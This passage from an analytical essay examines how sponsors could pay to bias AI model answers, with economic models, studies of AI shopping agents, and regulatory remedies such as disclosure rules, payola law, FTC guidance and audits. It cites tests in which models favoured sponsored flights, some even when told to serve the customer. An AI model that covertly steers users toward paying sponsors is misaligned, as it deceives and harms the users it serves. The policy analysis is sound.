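The example also lets sponsors make take-it-or-leave-it offers, but a provider that runs its own auction can set a minimum price. If Atlas had to negotiate with a provider of equal bargaining power, it would pay $7.5 million for its tilt of 1 instead of $5 million. As with lobbies, the higher price could discourage some sponsors from taking part.

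### Is an answer without tilt always good for users?

The example assumes users lose nothing at a tilt of zero. Recent work on AI shoppers suggests this is too simple, because people can misread good advice and sellers can change their prices.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes a shopping site that sells a high-quality product and a low-quality one. An AI assistant shows some customers the high-quality product beside a middling one from another seller. The high-quality product is still their best choice, and competition has made it cheaper. But it costs much more than the middling product for a small improvement, and the price difference catches their attention. Some of them switch to the middling product and lose more in quality than they save, even though the assistant ranked both products correctly.

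An AI agent that chose for these customers would avoid this mistake. In Guo and colleagues' model, the site earns at least as much from such an agent as from an assistant that leaves the choice to the customer. But the site also chooses which products to sell, because it earns commissions only on those. The combination of agent and products it prefers can leave customers as a group worse off than before it introduced AI.

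Sellers' reactions can also reverse the ranking of two assistants. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) compared two versions of a small AI buyer choosing between subscription contracts. One used a calculator to work out each contract's cost and picked the best offer 84% of the time. The other was given the correct totals but compared the offers itself, and picked the best one 69% of the time.

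Ning then let simulated sellers choose their prices and how complicated to make their terms. In the worst equilibrium for consumers, the less accurate buyer left them with a surplus of 53, compared with 33 for the more accurate one. When Ning recalculated the equilibria with resampled scenarios, the difference ranged from −13 to 34, so it is not certain which buyer is better. The result does show that testing accuracy on fixed offers can miss much of what matters to consumers.

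*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which half the customers had assistants that could cancel unwanted extras. The assistants saved these customers $13.70 a day when sellers could not respond, but $8.70 when sellers could raise their daily rates. Customers without assistants did not pay detectably more. Even a provider with a very high welfare weight may therefore be unable to keep the whole benefit for its users, because sellers can recover part of it by raising prices, without offering the provider anything.

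### One policy for millions of questions

A government can raise the tariff on steel without changing the tariff on cloth, but a provider that tilts its answers through training may not be able to limit the tilt to one subject. Suppose that training the assistant to favour Atlas also makes it more likely to recommend well-known brands of medicine, where a tilt of x costs users 9x² instead of x². A provider that counts both effects maximises 10x − 5(x² + 9x²) and chooses a tilt of only 0.1. If it checks only the answers about hotels, it chooses a tilt of 1, and people asking about medicines lose $9 million.

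Side effects like these can protect users, but only if the provider looks for them. Auctions that act on one answer at a time avoid most of these side effects, which makes tilt easier for the provider to sell.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument about drug companies to many users who want different things. If the companies' aims meet a similar condition and companies can offer different models to different users, every user can do as well as they would with a fully aligned model. This guarantee may not hold when everyone shares a single model.

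Finally, a provider can change what people buy without meaning to, whereas a government usually knows which tariff it has changed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that updating the model behind an AI shopping agent can shift demand between sellers even when the products on offer stay the same. After such an update, Birch could lose bookings even though Atlas had paid nothing, and might start bidding to win them back.

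## Which rules and designs would change who prevails?

Suppose again that Atlas is the only hotel chain bidding and that users notice only a fifth of the harm, which gives the provider an effective welfare weight of 1. The table shows what several rules would do if they worked as intended:

| Rule | Effective welfare weight | Tilt | Users lose, before any damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | $25 million |
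| Provider pays damages for a tenth of the harm | 1.1 | 4.5 | $20.7 million |
| Provider pays damages for all the harm | 2 | 2.5 | $6.3 million |
| Labels help users notice two-fifths of the harm | 2 | 2.5 | $6.3 million |
| Audits reveal all the harm | 5 | 1 | $1 million |
| Nobody may pay for answers | – | 0 | 0 |

Labels might do better than this, because Atlas would probably gain less from a recommendation if users knew Atlas had paid for it. But labels won't work if people don't read them, nor will a ban if the provider ignores it.

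### Forbidding bids

Who gains from a ban depends on whether the bidders are pushing the answers in the same direction. When Atlas and Birch bid against each other, a ban saves the two chains $7.8 million but saves users only $40,000. When the bidders are the two pill makers, who both push the answers the same way, a ban saves users $4 million.

A partial ban can make answers worse. If the law stopped only Birch from bidding, the tilt would rise from 0.2 to 1, and users would lose $1 million instead of $40,000. OpenAI's advertising rules are similarly one-sided, although they cover only the space below the answer. A public health agency can't buy an advert warning about a product, but the product's maker may be able to buy one promoting it.

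The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied since October 2025. It requires each political advert to have a label that names the sponsor and a notice that gives details such as the amount paid. It also bars most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election or referendum. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU, even though the regulation mostly requires disclosure.

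The regulation covers paid political messages whatever the means of publication, which should include a message that a party pays to have included in an assistant's answers. It is less clear what happens when a campaign labels its own web page correctly and an assistant repeats the argument without the label. The websites that Clock Tower X ran for Israel carried a statement about who was behind them, but someone who reads only a chatbot's summary would not see it. Providers could design their assistants to pass such statements on to users.

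In the United States, a ban on paid political answers would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political speech more than commercial advertising. Congress has started with adverts to children instead. The CHATBOT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would ban targeted adverts to minors. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes it as an early test of whether Congress can write rules for chatbots that survive such challenges. According to the Office of Sen. Edward Markey, the Youth AI Privacy Act would ban all chatbot adverts to minors. OpenAI already keeps adverts away from people it believes are under 18, so these bills would mainly turn a company policy into a legal duty.

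Schneier on Security proposes banning adverts for dangerous products such as cigarettes. This would not stop companies paying to influence answers about hotels or insurance, but it would be easier to enforce than a ban on every payment that affects an answer, because anyone can recognise a cigarette advert.

### What happened when radio stations sold airplay?

In the 1950s, American record companies paid disc jockeys to play their records, a practice known as *payola*. Like a shared assistant today, a radio station made choices that many people relied on without being able to tell whether they were based on merit.

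After a scandal, Congress tightened the law in 1960. Section 317 of the Communications Act requires a station that broadcasts something for payment to announce during the broadcast who paid for it. Section 507 requires the people who make or accept such payments to tell the station about them. Breaking that rule can lead to a year in prison.

Disclosure rules allow a radio station to play a song for money as long as it says so. But a record company wants listeners to think the station chose the song because it is good, and an announcement spoils that impression. A disclosure rule can therefore work much like a ban when the value of the payment depends on secrecy. It would probably have a similar effect on paid recommendations hidden in an AI assistant's answers.

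Payola continued, with record companies hiring independent promoters who passed money and gifts to stations. In 2005 Sony BMG paid $10 million to settle an investigation by New York's attorney general, and in 2007 four large radio companies paid $12.5 million to settle one by the Federal Communications Commission. The law may still have reduced payola, but investigators were finding it at some of the industry's largest companies 45 years after Congress acted.

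A ban is even easier to get around with an assistant, since anyone can publish a web page. If the law banned payments to the provider, a hotel could spend money on its website instead and keep some of its influence over the assistant.

The payola rules apply to broadcasters, so they do not cover ChatGPT, even when it answers aloud. Two of their features would still be useful in a law about assistants. First, the duty to disclose falls on payers as well as stations. Second, stations airing political programmes must also disclose scripts, recordings and other material supplied free to get it on air. A similar rule might cover a government that supplies articles for assistants to find. But an assistant's provider may not know who paid for a web page, whereas a station knows who sent it a recording.

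### Does a rule for search results cover an answer?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The law applies to AI companies as it does to other businesses, but it is uncertain what they have to disclose and how.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has advised search engines on distinguishing adverts from natural results since 2002. Its staff updated the advice in 2013, when the FTC warned that failing to distinguish them clearly could be deceptive. Engle (2013), in a covering letter to specialised search engines, said companies could either separate adverts from other results or make clear that the results depended partly on payment.

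TechRadar's *FTC to search engines* quotes the FTC's staff as saying that the principle applies whatever form search takes, and they mentioned voice assistants. But their advice assumes a page of separate results. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, they recommend putting a label immediately in front of an advert or in the upper left corner of a block of adverts. If an auction has changed the probability of every word in an answer, there is no separate advert or block to label. Engle's second option fits that case better, because a notice could cover the whole answer.

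*Paid inclusion* is another weak point. A company pays to appear in a search engine's listings, but the payment does not improve its rank. Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”* says search engines seemed to ignore or reinterpret the FTC's guidance on this. Assistants could raise the same problem if they recommended only shops that had signed a commercial agreement, but ranked those shops fairly.

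FTC staff came closest to addressing assistants directly in a 2023 blog post, *The Luring Test*. Atleson advised companies to distinguish paid from unpaid material in a generative model's output, and to tell people when a commercial relationship was steering them towards a product. Common Dreams reported that in 2025, under new leadership, the FTC removed four years of business guidance from its website, including guidance on AI. The removal did not change the statute, but it left companies less sure how the FTC would apply it.

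In July 2026 the FTC took up hidden influence again, this time in a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) about companies that secretly steer their models towards ideological goals. The FTC argues that because companies advertise their assistants as trying to give the best answer, it may be deceptive to train them to put something else first without telling users. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a company could avoid this by disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the assistant's behaviour departs from what users expect, the more prominent and lasting the disclosure would have to be.

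The proposal is about ideology, but the same argument would apply to a company that secretly put a sponsor first. Even in final form, the proposal would create no new legal duties, and courts have not yet tested it.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that a language model has no simple standard of accuracy. In the strictest technical sense, a model is accurate if it matches the probabilities of the text it learned from, which may not match the facts or what consumers expect. This is a serious problem for a regulator deciding whether an answer about history has an ideological slant. It matters less for sponsorship, because the regulator can check whether somebody paid to change the answer and whether users knew, without deciding what the best answer would have been.

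European law has a similar gap. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark adverts and name who paid for them. Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also keep a public archive of their adverts. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, while an assistant writes a private answer to one person. An assistant that searches the web may count as a search engine, since the definition allows results "in any format", but one that answers only from the model's training fits that definition poorly.

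The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive avoids some of this difficulty because it applies to businesses in general. It always prohibits hiding payments for higher search rankings or for promotion in editorial content. A sponsored answer resembles both, but the directive was not written with assistants in mind, so a court would have to decide which comparison fits.

### A bill about paid answers

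Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 August 2026. The bill would require any company that runs an assistant with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a commercial arrangement affects what an answer mentions, how it ranks things or what it leaves out. It would also cover system prompts, retrieved material and training data that a third party has supplied or funded under such an arrangement.

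The notice would have to be visible without scrolling, describe the commercial relationship and stay with the conversation if the user saved or shared it. Users could also ask whether a commercial arrangement had affected any answer they received, and companies could not instruct an assistant to deny one. Letting users ask suits how people behave, since participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues were more likely to question the chatbot than to click on the advertising label.

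*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Seth Magaziner's office, cites a study in which almost all models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. This appears to be the study by Wu and colleagues, who instructed the models to favour sponsors. Their results show what could happen if a company gave such instructions, but are not evidence that any company does.

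The bill's definition of a commercial arrangement may be too broad, because it includes any exchange of money, data or preferential access that influences an answer. OpenAI pays news publishers for the use of their articles, so an answer based on one of those articles might need a notice, although the money goes to the publisher and nobody has bid for the answer. If notices appear on a large share of answers, users will learn to ignore them. Read literally, the definition also covers Israel's contract with Clock Tower X, which a provider might not know about.

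In another respect the bill is too narrow, because a provider that favours its own hotel rooms has no arrangement with a third party and so would have nothing to disclose. The bill would also require companies to keep a register of their commercial arrangements, but only an internal one. If the register were public, a researcher could see that Atlas was paying and then look for signs of it in the answers.

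It is uncertain how much better users would choose if they were informed. Tang and colleagues report that people responded 19.1% more positively to products when GPT-4o advertised them without a label than in any other condition, which suggests that a label can remove some of an advert's appeal. But each group had only about 30 people, and in the larger experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people chose a sponsored book despite the labels. A disclosure rule may also deter companies from making deals that they would have to disclose.

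### Making harm more expensive

A provider that has to pay for the harm it causes will treat that harm as its own cost. But in the table, damages equal to a tenth of the harm barely reduce the tilt, and actual damages may be even lower. Users won't sue if they never learn that a better hotel was available, and those who find out have probably lost too little to hire a lawyer.

Magaziner's bill addresses the second problem. An injured user could claim up to $1,000 per violation, even for a much smaller loss, and more if the company acted knowingly. The company would also pay the user's legal fees. Suppose a provider earns 50 cents each time it shows a user a hidden paid recommendation. If one in a thousand of those users wins $1,000, the provider pays an average of $1 in damages per recommendation and loses money. Companies could reasonably object that an honest mistake in a label, repeated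 over millions of answers, could cost them billions.

Companies can already be held liable for breaking some promises. OpenAI publicly promises that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers, so secretly breaking that promise would be a clear case of deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A company that made no such promise would be harder to pursue. But the promise can be enforced only if somebody can find out that OpenAI has broken it.

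US officials have begun to question AI companies about advertising in chatbots. In January Senator Edward Markey wrote to the heads of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, to ask how they would protect users if they introduced it, according to the Office of Sen. Edward Markey's *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement* (2026). In June New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that the coalition includes 42 attorneys general and that advertising is among the subjects covered. The subpoena does not mean that the states have found anything wrong, but it can obtain contracts and internal messages, which no test of ChatGPT's answers can.

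A *duty of loyalty* would go further than disclosure. Such a duty forbids lawyers and trustees to put their own interests or a third party's ahead of the client's. Public Citizen's list of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, includes a bill introduced in North Carolina in 2025 that contains a duty of loyalty. In the model, a strictly enforced duty would act like a very high welfare weight, so a sponsor could still pay for the space beside an answer but not for a worse answer.

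A duty of loyalty would have to concern results, since some models in Wu and colleagues' tests kept favouring sponsors even when instructed to act only in the customer's best interests. Courts would also have to decide what is best for a user who wants a cheap room, a short walk and a sea view. And if they treated advertising itself as disloyal, providers might end their free plans, which would hurt people who can't afford a subscription. The stricter advertising rules that Tang and colleagues suggest for areas such as health, where bad advice does the most damage, would limit both problems.

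### Who could act for users?

An auditor can notice harm that no individual user would. Suppose an assistant recommends Atlas in 10% of its answers without sponsorship and 12% with it. Nobody planning a holiday could detect the difference, but an auditor who put roughly 3,800 questions to each version would have an 80% chance of finding it. The audit would cost very little compared with the amounts at stake.

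The auditor would need the provider's help, because outsiders can't switch the sponsorship off. The provider might also recognise the auditor's account and give it answers with less sponsor influence. An audit should therefore examine the contracts, system prompts and training records as well as the answers.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and to give approved researchers access to data. The audits check whether a company is meeting its duties under the Act, so they need not measure tilt. Companies also choose their own auditors, who may not want to lose a client. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor for each audit and charging the company for it.

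Advert archives work well when thousands of people see the same advert. But if an assistant writes a new sponsored answer for every user, the archive would have to hold private conversations or leave out the sponsored answers, which are the most important part. It could instead record each sponsor, the sum it paid and the subjects it paid for, along with the assistant's answers to a standard set of questions.

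Once somebody has found the harm, users need a way to act together. EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people. This partly solves the free-rider problem Olson described, because nobody has to organise millions of hotel guests. But free-riding also makes such an organisation hard to fund, and it may have to cover hotels, insurance, medicines and everything else on a far smaller budget than a single hotel chain's.

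Schneier on Security suggests changing the agent instead, by having government agencies build AI models under public oversight. A public provider would not need advertising income, and people could compare its answers with a commercial assistant's. But politicians would control its budget, and lobbies can make offers to politicians, so a public assistant might give excellent advice about hotels but poor advice about steel tariffs.
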